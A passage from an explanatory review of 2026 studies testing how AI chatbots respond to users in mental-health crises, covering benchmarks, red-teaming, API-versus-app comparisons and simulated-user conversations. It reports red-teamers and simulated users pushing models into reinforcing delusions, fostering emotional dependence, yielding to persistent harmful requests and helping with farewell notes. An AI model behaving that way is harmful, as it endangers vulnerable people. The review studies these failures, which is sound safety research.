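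They tested 22 models this way, on 3,922 failed criteria, and excluded one model that couldn't reliably tell a deliberately weak reply from a clinician's. The table breaks down the weight the remaining models lost by failing those criteria, according to their answers.

| The model's answers | Share of lost weight |
|---|---|
| Preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own had left out | 7.1% |
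| Preferred the clinician's reply without naming the omission | 3.9% |
| Could apply the criterion, but did not prefer the reply that met it | 85.0% |
| Could not tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% |

Inability to tell the replies apart explains very little of the lost weight. The models usually identified that the clinician's reply included the step, but still didn't rate it as the better message. This result doesn't depend on the questionable disclaimer criteria, because the share for resources alone was also 85%. In 39.4% of their explanations about resources, the models gave reasons why leaving the step out was right.

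So the models' responses may reflect a different standard from the clinicians', not just a failure to meet the same one. If so, training a model to recognise crises better would do little to close the gap. Its developer would first have to decide which standard should apply, and the experiment can't settle that because it doesn't show which responses would actually help a given person.

The 85% is probably an overestimate of the disagreement about standards. The models were comparing whole messages, so a model could reject the clinician's reply because of its tone or length rather than the missing step. When Rein and colleagues replaced the clinician's reply with one from another model that also met the criterion, the share of comparisons in which the models preferred the alternative rose from 10.4% to 34.0%, so some of the original preference must have been about how the clinicians write.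 The models still didn't choose the alternative in about two-thirds of cases.

The experiment also doesn't explain why the models left the step out. Choosing between two finished replies is easier than writing one, and a model's reasons for a choice may have nothing to do with how it produced the original text. In a follow-up, Rein and colleagues took 300 cases in which a model had preferred the clinician's reply and correctly identified what its own was missing. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write the message it would now send. The new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

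### Longer conversations

Models scored 74.2% on single-turn conversations and 68.5% on multi-turn ones. Rein and colleagues don't conclude that this gap shows drift, since the multi-turn situations may be harder and the clinicians may have asked for more in them. The model also has to follow on from its own earlier replies, which may have taken the conversation in an unhelpful direction. The researchers tried to measure drift directly by having the clinicians rate each reply for safety, but they dropped the measure because the clinicians' ratings agreed barely more than chance would predict (κ of about 0.03).

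The difference also depends on how multi-turn conversations are scored. The graders count only what the model does in its last reply, reasoning that a step it has since abandoned doesn't help the person. In 25 of the 120 multi-turn conversations in the coded sample, an earlier reply included a route to human help that the last reply left out. Someone who saw a helpline number two messages ago can still scroll up to it, so these may not all be failures.

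Rein and colleagues tested the alternative on a sample of 41 multi-turn conversations, giving credit for a step taken in any reply. This changed 193 of 1,500 verdicts (about 13%) from "not met" to "met". An increase of that size across the benchmark would more than erase the six-point difference. The more generous rule favors longer conversations, which give the model more chances to meet each criterion. Even so, the comparison can't show whether models get worse as a conversation continues.

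A script of three fixed messages also can't show what happens when a bad reply makes a person push back or become more desperate. This is one reason other researchers use simulated users.

DistressBench also has an annex of 20 much longer transcripts, about 40 exchanges each, in which human red-teamers tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, behave badly. They succeeded in 18. The most common problem, in 15 transcripts, was that the model went along with the person instead of responding to the crisis. It also encouraged emotional dependence in ten transcripts and reinforced delusions in ten.

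These transcripts show that a determined person can make at least one model go badly wrong over a long conversation. They don't show how often that happens with ordinary users, because the red-teamers were trying to cause it and half the transcripts concern psychosis. The red-teamers also labelled whole conversations, not individual replies, so the labels don't show when the model first went wrong.

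### A filter that missed the most dangerous cases

Rein and colleagues reached the models through an API, which lets other software send messages to a model and receive its replies. An API usually lacks some of the protections in a consumer app, but it may still have others. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the final reply came back empty in up to 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter.

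The blank replies arrived in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for real answers. In 46 conversations, the blanks appeared at exactly the same points in all three attempts, although the model's wording varied every time. Both facts suggest that a fixed check stopped the exchange before the model could answer. Rein and colleagues couldn't determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model. People using Claude's own app might never encounter it.

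The filter seems to have reacted to agitation more than to danger. It left 34.2% of the conversations about escalating distress without a final reply, along with 15.3% of those about uncontrolled anger and 13.0% of those about psychosis. It did the same to only 0.8% of those in the suicide planning category, so nearly all of the plainest suicide plans reached the model. The results by stage fit this pattern less well. Across all categories, 17.8% of conversations in which the person was planning some form of harm ended without a final reply, compared with 2.4% of those in which they were only thinking about it.

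Answering someone who discloses a suicide plan is right, so the low figure is not a fault in itself. The fault is the blank replies, each of which would have counted as a success in a test that checked only for harmful content. The filter also distorted the comparison between two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5, at 71.6% against 69.4%, only because fewer of its replies were blank. On the conversations that both versions answered, it scored lower, at 72.6% against 74.9%.

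### The banner in ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a helpline banner when it should. ChatGPT Health is a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days, they entered descriptions of patients through its public website and recorded how urgently it recommended care for each patient.

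Seven of the patients had suicidal thoughts. The researchers wrote two versions of each description, one with medical data such as blood test results and one without, to make 14 vignettes. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 16 variants of each vignette, or 224 messages in all. The banner, which read "Help is available" and linked to the 988 line, appeared for at least one variant in only four of the 14 vignettes, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables.

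| Patient | Banner shown, with medical data | Banner shown, without medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, with a method in mind | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts, worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other patients with suicidal thoughts | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The first patient was equally at risk in both versions, yet adding a set of normal test results made the banner disappear every time. The data had the opposite effect for the second patient, so the explanation can't just be that medical data distracts the system from the crisis. The researchers could see only whether the banner appeared, not what triggered it.

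Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and call the pattern inverted, saying the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. The evidence for this is thin. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients with a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) to the rest, and 23 of those 25 came from a single patient. The data clearly show that the banner was unpredictable, but not that it favoured the less dangerous cases.

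In all 32 responses to the first patient, with or without the banner, ChatGPT Health said to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. The researchers had asked for replies in a fixed format, with a short explanation and one of four levels of urgency. This format made the replies easy to compare but left little room for the support a chatbot might offer in an ordinary conversation.

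The written reply therefore often partly made up for the banner's failure, but someone who needed help that night would have been better off with a number to call. The study covers three days in January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since.

### The same attacks on the API and the app

Researchers can find out what a finished product adds to a model by running the same test on both. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study at McGill University in Canada, did this for three of its four chatbots. A language model played an attacker without a fixed script, beginning with a harmless question and working towards a harmful request over as many as 20 exchanges. The requests covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill, including material that could lead a child to self-harm. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot produced the harmful content in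 full.

| Chatbot | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks on the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but the researchers can't tell whether the difference comes from OpenAI's extra protections, the different models, or both. They tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly used a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes a more capable one, GPT-5.5. Gemini's consumer product showed no sign of extra protection. Claude's model refused nearly everything by itself, so extra protections in its app could make little difference.

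Meta AI's low figure came largely from a classifier that blocked 87% of the conversations. Much of this blocking happened at the opening question, before the attacker had asked for anything dangerous. A classifier so easily triggered stops attacks, but it might also cut off people who mention self-harm because they want help, which the audit did not test.

Steel and colleagues also recorded whether each product offered a helpline or similar resource in the conversations about self-harm. Claude's app did so in 11 of 12, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five. Across all the products and APIs, when a chatbot offered a resource, it did so by the fourth exchange in 86% of conversations. A chatbot that had not offered one by then seldom did so later, even though the requests kept getting worse.

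These counts are a poor guide to how often a person in crisis would get a referral, because they are small and the imagined user was trying to extract harmful material, not asking for support. In three conversations, the chatbot offered a crisis resource and still produced the harmful content, so a referral does not guarantee a safe reply.

### Why API results don't carry over to products

The evidence doesn't show that chat products are always safer than the models inside them, so researchers can't treat API test results as a worst case. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT in 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each, half through the API and half through the ordinary chat interface. A simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and pseudo-scientific ideas. OpenAI offered these API models so that developers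 could evaluate how the models in the chat product behave.

ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, and showed only about half as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat interface did somewhat worse. The exact 40-to-1 ratio means little, because there were only 14 conversations in each condition and a ratio that large can arise when the lower number is close to zero. The change of direction between the two models matters more, because it means researchers can't simply adjust API results to estimate how a chatbot behaves in the chat interface.

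General benchmarks show a similar problem. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered identical questions, none about a crisis, through the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and the answers were more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. They tried to make the API behave like the chat product by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts and changing the settings, which reduced the difference in some cases but did not reliably remove it. An outside researcher who wants to know how a product behaves therefore has to test the product itself, which is slower and more expensive.

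Even then, the result may soon be out of date. When a new version of Gemini came out during the Canadian audit, Steel and colleagues repeated their API tests. The overall rate of successful attacks changed little, from 58% to 62%, but the rates for particular harms changed much more. Attacks involving self-harm succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts, down from 10, while those involving cyberbullying succeeded in all 6, up from 1. The new version also offered a crisis resource in 9 of 12 self-harm conversations, up from 2.

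Unlike Gemini, ChatGPT-5 changed its behaviour without a new version name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with tests that another researcher had run through the same API in August. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October that ratio had roughly reversed.

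## Tests with simulated users over many turns

Unlike a fixed script, a simulated user can react to what the chatbot being tested writes. Researchers give the simulated user a persona, which describes a person's situation and what they want from the conversation. After the simulated user and chatbot exchange messages, a grader scores the whole conversation, each exchange, or both.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues describe one such test, SIM-VAIL, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Psychiatrists wrote 30 personas, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance, playing down symptoms or getting approval for a risky decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona three times with each of nine chatbots,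 for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if Sonnet 4.5 judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as encouraging self-harm or fostering dependence, and Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange separately.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) follow the same steps in VERA-MH, a test whose first version covers only suicide risk. They simulate conversations, have a language model judge them, and use its judgements to rate the chatbot.

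The automated graders in these tests are imperfect, but human raters also disagree with each other. In a check on 375 SIM-VAIL exchanges, the correlation between a doctor's rating and the automated one was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The language models also tended to score their own replies more leniently than other models did, which matters for Sonnet 4.5 because it was both a grader and one of the nine chatbots.

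The simulated user's instructions largely determine what a failure rate means. In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user could not ask outright for self-harm instructions, but it planned its messages to make the chatbot fail. SIM-VAIL's failure rates, like the human red-teamers' results in DistressBench, therefore don't show how often a chatbot fails ordinary users. Even a simulated user that isn't trying to make the chatbot fail may differ from real people in other ways.

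### More chances to fail, or a higher risk each time

Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its replies don't become riskier. The risk of a bad reply may also rise as the conversation goes on (degradation).

Let hₜ be the risk that reply t is the first bad one, given that all the earlier replies were acceptable. Then:

P(at least one failure in n replies) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

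If longer conversations fail more often only because each reply adds another chance to fail, every h is the same. If the chatbot degrades during the conversation, later values of h are larger. The table compares these two cases. In the first, the risk stays at 1.4%, which was Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on clear-risk messages in Anthropic's single-turn test. In the second, which is invented, the risk starts at 1.4% and rises by half a percentage point with each reply.

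| Reply | Constant risk: this reply | Constant risk: any failure so far | Rising risk: this reply | Rising risk: any failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5th | 1.4% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| 10th | 1.4% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 31.1% |
| 20th | 1.4% | 24.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% |

Both chatbots would get the same score on a single-turn test, and both would fail in a larger share of long conversations than short ones. To tell them apart, a tester has to record at which turn each failure happens. If the risk is the same at every turn, a large enough single-turn test can measure it, and improving replies in general will reduce it. If the risk rises as the conversation goes on, only a test that reaches the later replies will find the problem.

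Risk can rise during a conversation even if the chatbot isn't getting worse, because the user's messages can become harder to handle. For example, a user might complain about a bad week in their first message and hint at suicide in their fifteenth.

### Persistent requests for harmful material

Replies get worse when a user keeps asking for something harmful. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three openly available models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

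For the shorter conversations, the researchers generated two versions of the message at every step, which gave 2,048 paths through each conversation, and repeated the process ten times. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier labelled safe at three points.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
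|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure is the share of replies that were safe at one point in a conversation, not the share of conversations that had stayed safe until then. If every reply carried the same risk regardless of what came before, the figures would stay level. They fall steeply, which is evidence that replies become less safe as conversations go on.

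However, the share of safe replies could have fallen even if the risk of a chatbot giving in for the first time never changed. Once it has given in, it may keep doing so because its earlier answer is now part of the conversation. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions may make later ones more likely, but they did not test this separately.

The researchers checked whether the simulated user had become more blatant. As the conversation went on, the classifier generally labelled a larger share of the user's messages safe, yet the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. Increasingly explicit requests therefore can't explain the decline. But a mildly worded follow-up can still ask for the same harmful material, so the pressure may have eased less than the labels suggest.

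Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to conversation length alone, because the user's repetition, the accumulated messages and the chatbot's own replies all increased together. Neither request concerned a crisis, and all three models are small. The results show what can happen when a determined user wants forbidden material. A person in distress who never asks for anything dangerous doesn't press the chatbot in that way.

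### Emotional pressure and the chatbot's own replies

Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar pattern in SIM-VAIL, which looked at conversations about mental health. The chatbots' scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, faster when the simulated user had mania or psychosis and more gradually with depression. The grader scored each exchange separately, so the rise wasn't just a reaction to a longer record of trouble. As in the previous study, this supports the view that the risk in each exchange rises, and not only that longer conversations give more chances to fail. However, the simulated user was again adapting its messages to draw out a failure.

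To find out what drove the rise, the researchers took about 500 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They rewrote the user's message just before the first such reply to put less pressure on the chatbot, then had the chatbot answer it. Because replies to the same message can vary, they also had the chatbot answer the original message again for comparison. The replies to the gentler messages were clearly less concerning.

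In the other experiment, the researchers left the user's message alone and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's score for concerning behaviour was about 0.4 points lower than in the unedited conversation. That is a small change on a ten-point scale, but it came from editing a single reply, and it didn't measurably fade over those exchanges.

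The user's pressure and the chatbot's earlier replies both seem to matter. The second experiment can't completely separate them, because the simulated user responded to the safer reply and may have become calmer. Neither experiment compared a short history with a long one while keeping everything else the same, so the researchers can't say how much of the rise was due to length.

### What the timing of a first failure reveals

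In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. They ended each conversation at the first failure and recorded when it happened. In one set of conversations, the patient followed a plan that escalated from everyday worries to more difficult demands. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and tried to exploit any weakness it found.

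The chatbots failed in 87.3% of conversations with planned escalation and 88% of those with adaptive pressure. We can't tell from these rates alone whether the risk rose during a conversation or stayed constant and added up over many exchanges. The timing of the first failure helps distinguish the two. If the risk were the same in every exchange, it would have to be about 10% to produce either failure rate over 20 exchanges. That constant risk implies an average time for the first failure among the conversations that failed.

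| Simulated patient | Conversations with a failure | Average first failure if the risk were constant | Average first failure observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned escalation | 87.3% | Exchange 7.3 | Exchange 9.2 |
| Adaptive pressure | 88% | Exchange 7.2 | Exchange 4.6 |

With planned escalation, the first failures came later than they would have if the risk had been constant, so the risk must have been lower at the start and higher afterwards. The difference is largest for DeepSeek-Chat, which failed in 98% of these conversations. Its first failure came at exchange 9.1 on average, compared with about exchange 5 if the risk had been constant. The obvious explanation is that the patients' demands became harder, as planned.

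With adaptive pressure, the failures came earlier than they would have if the risk had stayed constant. The simulated patient probably found the weak points quickly in most conversations, leaving a minority in which the chatbot resisted for much longer. For the same three chatbots, the risk of failure therefore rose over the conversation with one kind of user and fell with the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length alone weakens a chatbot's safety training.

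Most of these failures were also much less serious than a missed crisis referral. About half were guarantees the chatbot couldn't honestly make, such as promising someone they would definitely be fine. In others, the chatbot acted like a professional or encouraged the person to rely on it alone. Few replies condoned self-harm. Cheng and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.2, to write the patients, play them and judge the replies, although they checked a sample of the judgements by hand.

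### When a teenager pushes back

A cleaner way to study the user's influence is to copy a conversation at a chosen point and continue each copy differently. *SAFE-Teen* does this with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. When the chatbot offers help, the teenager accepts it in one version and declines it in another. When the chatbot refuses a request, the teenager accepts the refusal, rephrases the request or applies emotional pressure, depending on the version. The simulated teenager follows a course set by the clinicians rather than looking for ways to make the chatbot fail.

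The researchers ran 32,555 of these conversations, each up to 20 exchanges long, with 18 chatbots. Half the conversations included a system prompt that told the chatbot it was talking to a teenager and should put safety first. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back against a limit instead of accepting it.

| What the chatbot should have avoided | Rise without the teen-aware prompt | Rise with the prompt |
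|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Giving a mental health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Giving medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Giving a medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

The versions of the conversation were identical until the teenager's response, so that response must have caused the difference. This shows that the risk in a conversation depends on how the user behaves, but it isn't evidence that chatbots get worse as conversations get longer. The versions could also differ in length after they split, and a teenager who keeps asking gives the chatbot more opportunities to give in, which may explain some of the rise.

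When the teenager declined outside help, the chatbots got worse mainly at handling emotional dependence, and the teen-aware prompt prevented most of this effect. Without the prompt, the rate at which they failed to deal properly with the teenager's dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 chatbots got worse. With the prompt, the rate rose by only 1.6 points. Across all the safety criteria, chatbots without the prompt failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% of the time when the teenager declined it. With the prompt, the two rates were almost the same, at 12.7% and 12.9%.

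These rates are well below the 43.3% overall failure rate that *SAFE-Teen* reports without the prompt. The overall rate counts a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. The chances of failure accumulate here too, but across parallel conversations instead of successive replies. A chatbot that failed 20% of versions at random would fail at least one of three versions 49% of the time. The overall rate is useful for finding weaknesses, but it overstates how often a chatbot would fail a given criterion in a single conversation with a teenager.

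The reasoning that nine of the chatbots produced before replying was also saved, and another model analysed it. When the reasoning identified a risk and included a plan for everything the criterion required, 14% of the replies failed. The failure rate was 58% when it identified the risk but didn't include a plan for every step, and 66% when it didn't identify the risk. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but included a decision to skip or postpone a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused it.

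The grader failed 68% of the replies in which the chatbot had decided to skip or postpone a step. That decision may sometimes be reasonable, since repeating a suggestion that someone has just rejected can drive them away. But a chatbot can respond to a refusal in other ways, such as asking what makes that option difficult or suggesting a different person to talk to.

### Danger that emerges indirectly

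Someone who reveals suicidal thoughts through hints, or a little at a time, may never send a message that makes the danger clear. The chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* handled such indirect risk badly about half the time, with or without the teen-aware prompt. The rate of failure to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%. The prompt evidently did much less to help chatbots recognise hints than to stop them from encouraging dependence.

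The saved reasoning suggests why. It left out the important detail in the teenager's opening message only 1% of the time, but in 30% of cases it mentioned the detail without treating it as a sign of danger. The researchers caution that saved reasoning may omit some of what influenced a reply. If the pattern is real, though, the difficulty is more in understanding what the teenager wrote than in keeping track of it.

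SAFE-Teen's criteria for suicide risk drew partly on VERA-MH and on a suicide benchmark from the company mpathic. They cover whether the chatbot asks about immediate safety and intent, and whether it helps the teenager find support that is actually available. A chatbot could fail by never asking a question that would have revealed the danger, even if its replies contained nothing harmful.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026), a much smaller study with similar findings, tested three openly available mental health chatbots. When asked about suicide directly in 50 messages, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. But when a simulated patient disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several exchanges, all three failed to recognise the growing danger in at least some conversations.

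*TherapyProbe* doesn't measure how often such failures would happen, because its search method kept returning to the lines of conversation most likely to end in failure. The search found 67 distinct failures, 15 of which involved a worsening crisis, compared with 29 failures when the patient's tactics were chosen at random with the same computing budget. An automated detector identified the failures. In a separate check, about 18% of its reports of crisis failures were false alarms, so perhaps 12 of the 15 were real.

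In the most common failure in the study, the user expresses hopelessness, the chatbot sympathises, and the user then discloses something darker. By about the twelfth exchange, the user sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot is still calling those feelings valid without suggesting help or a way to cope. No single reply is bad, but when Chandra and colleagues showed such transcripts to two psychologists and a counsellor, all three found them concerning and rated their severity at 3.8 out of 5 on average.

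Sympathy is a good response to a first mention of despair, and it would usually pass a single-turn test of harmlessness. It becomes a failure when the chatbot offers nothing else while the person gets worse. This failure doesn't come from small chances adding up over many replies, or from each reply being riskier than the last. A grader that scores each reply separately could pass every one, which is the main reason to grade the whole conversation as well.

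### Conversations that become safer

Longer conversations don't always go badly. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 810 conversations by how the scores changed over time and found four patterns. In the first, concerning behaviour grew gradually, and in the second it appeared almost at once and stayed high. The third showed almost no increase, and in the fourth the chatbot's behaviour became concerning and then improved. The groups overlap a good deal, so they are better understood as tendencies than as distinct types.

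The safest chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly deteriorated at all. Only two of its 90 conversations contained a seriously concerning reply followed by another exchange. It averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, where 1 is the best possible score. Because Claude models also played the user and did the grading, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles. The score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

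A long conversation can also give a chatbot better reasons for caution. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots treated an important detail as a safety concern in their saved reasoning for 69% of opening messages, rising to 79% after the teenager had partly disclosed the detail and 89% after a full disclosure. A longer conversation can contain more evidence that the person is in danger, but also more pressure from the user and more of the chatbot's own mistakes. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the user as well as the number of exchanges.

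### Help and harm in the same reply

Transluce ran the largest of these tests, with 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It included more than 50,000 conversations, which averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides. Automated graders looked for 14 kinds of behaviour, which the lab had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. But many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the results don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

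The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often connected people with human support. Since the same simulated users talked to old and new models, easier conversations can't explain the improvement. But these rates are for whole conversations, so they don't show whether models failed because more turns gave them more chances to make a mistake or because they got worse as the conversation went on. A model could have improved by making fewer mistakes throughout or by declining less towards the end.

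Many of the remaining problems arose when a chatbot treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing even when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. For example, a chatbot might urge someone to seek support and then provide the text that should have raised concern.

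Replies that combine harmful content with a protective response are better than the older pattern of harmful content with no protective response. But this combination means the share of replies containing a crisis referral can rise while people continue to receive harmful help. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, so its results show both trends.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access so it could compare their models in consumer apps with the API versions. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. Someone using one of these apps could therefore see a helpline number next to a reply that helps them write a farewell note.

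## How simulated users differ from real people

Developers could try to close the gap between tests and real use by making simulated users more lifelike, as Transluce did using information about real chats. A randomised study from the University of Oxford had real people and simulated users consult the same chatbots, and its results suggest how much more lifelike simulated users would need to be.

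In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. The ten problems ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each problem, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

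The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and had a language model play the participant in another 300 conversations.

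| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Although the models could give most of the right answers, people who used them chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, who looked things up for themselves. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' odds. If a third of the chatbot users named one, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

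### Where the exchange broke down

Some of the loss in accuracy happened before the models replied. With the full description, the models named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time, but in conversations with real participants they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants had left out important information in their first message, though seven of them mentioned more symptoms later.

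Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly sent to emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK. A person looking for a crisis line could also be given an incomplete or foreign number.

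The simulated participants were a poor guide to which problems real people would find difficult. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and problem, either all ten simulated participants chose the right level of care or none did. On problems where simulated participants scored 10 points higher on level of care, real ones scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten problems per model. A tester relying on the simulation would also have expected real people to do better overall than they did.

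This study tested medical triage, so its percentages don't carry over to suicidal crises. The participants weren't ill or frightened and had no reason to hide a symptom, whereas someone thinking about suicide may be ashamed of it or afraid of what will happen if they say so. On the other hand, a helpline number is easier to use than a list of possible diagnoses. The models also date from 2024, and the simulated participants had fairly basic instructions. But people in a suicidal crisis probably leave things out too, and a test that gives the chatbot a complete account of someone's situation doesn't include those omissions.

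### Too polite and too open

Early versions of the simulated users in VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test built on simulated conversations, had obvious faults. According to Belli and colleagues, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, sometimes with their state of mind between asterisks. They also thanked the chatbot profusely and spent a long time on pleasantries. The developers told them to write as their personas would, and to leave if they no longer expected anything useful from the chatbot. Many then broke off in apparent frustration. That is more lifelike, but it doesn't show how often real people give up, because the developers had told the simulated users when to leave.

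In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 90 conversations from an early version of VERA-MH with ten personas. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the simulated users a median rating of 4 for how realistic they seemed as people with mental health concerns, but 3 for how realistically they communicated. Some said repetition was the clearest sign that a user was simulated, and the developers have since given simulated users a memory of what they have already said.

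Disclosure was a more serious problem. Each persona had instructions to disclose suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. If the three levels were equally common, random ratings would match a third of the time. Clinicians may have disagreed about what counts as moderate, which could explain some of the mismatch. Still, chatbots have the most trouble with people who disclose little, and a tester who sorted these conversations by the personas' instructions would not know which ones actually involved low disclosure.

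Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk more often, in 71.6% of cases. When they didn't match, the clinicians nearly always saw less danger than the persona was supposed to convey. The automated grader agreed well with the clinicians' majority view, scoring 0.81 after correction for chance. It could therefore grade a conversation correctly even when the persona hadn't come across as the testers intended.

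It isn't clear what clinicians should compare simulated conversations with. Belli and colleagues point out that therapists know therapy sessions best, but people tend to be much more direct with chatbots than in therapy. A large set of real chats would be a better standard.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, made that comparison with about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, 62 of them on mental health. They summarised what each person was trying to do and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with a chatbot. They then compared the real and simulated users as groups, on eight dimensions:

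- what the user asks for at each step
- the feedback they give the chatbot
- the emotions they express
- the personal details they reveal
- what they seem to know about the subject
- how much they write
- how readable and varied their language is
- how many language errors they make

One simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. The other six were made by having each of three general models play either just "a human user" or a detailed persona suited to the task. The table covers three of the dimensions. For feedback and personal details, it gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares of each category. Zero means the shares are identical.

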